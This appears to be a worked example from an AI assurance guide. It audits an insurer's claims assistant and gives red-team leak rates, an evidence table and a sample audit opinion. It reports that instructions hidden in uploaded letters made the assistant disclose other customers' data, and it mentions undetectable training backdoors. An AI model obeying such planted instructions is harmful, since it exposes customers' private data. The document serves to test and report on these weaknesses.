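In March the testers ran 60 attacks on version 12 of the assistant, 50 times each. Fifty of the attacks were typed requests, and none of those 2,500 runs leaked. The other ten were instructions hidden in uploaded letters, and 21 of those 500 runs leaked. The overall rate is 0.7 percent, which is within the 1 percent the insurer claimed.

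But 4.2 percent of the runs with letters leaked, and the average doesn't show this. The insurer could have lowered the average simply by adding more typed attacks. The auditor therefore has to report the letters separately, even though the claim is true as written. No typed attack succeeded, but if the auditor cautiously counts each of the 50 attacks as one test, other typed attacks of the same kinds could still succeed up to 5.8 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence.

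| Claim | Evidence | Strength | Gaps | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 percent of test runs leaked | 3,000 graded runs on version 12, with 21 leaks | Strong for the agreed attacks | New kinds of attack | Supported, with reasonable assurance |
| No customer saw another's data from January to March | Request log, database log and complaints | Weak, because administrators can edit both logs | A lost week, and an unexplained complaint from that week | No opinion |
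| The live classifier is the approved one | Matching hashes and a valid signature from the publisher | Strong | A backdoor from training would not show | Supported, with reasonable assurance |
| The vendor served the same model throughout the tests | Model name in the vendor's records, and repeated statistical tests | Moderate | No hash, and the tests can miss a closely related model | Nothing found against it; limited assurance |
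| The insurer knows every component | Bill of materials compared with network logs and payments | Strong, because the auditor found the omission directly | Other forgotten services may exist | Contradicted by the letter-reading service |
| Outside experts tried to break the assistant | November record and the test copy's log | Good evidence of weaknesses, poor evidence of safety | Version 11 only, and no letters | Supported for version 11 only |

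The auditor gives the vendor's model card almost no weight because the vendor didn't share the test runs behind its privacy score. In a separate letter, the auditor recommends that the insurer run the text of letters through the classifier and restrict the assistant in code to the logged-in customer's file. The second change would also have made the February complaint much easier to resolve.

The opinion itself can be short:

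> We tested version 12 of the claims assistant in March. In our opinion, it disclosed another customer's data in no more than 1 percent of runs of the agreed attacks. All 21 disclosures came through uploaded letters, which the guardrail does not check. We express no opinion on whether customers saw others' data between January and March, because the insurer lost a week of logs and we could not resolve a complaint from that week. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the vendor changed its model during the tests. This opinion lapses on 30 September, or earlier if the model, guardrail, instructions, tools or data sources change or an incident occurs.
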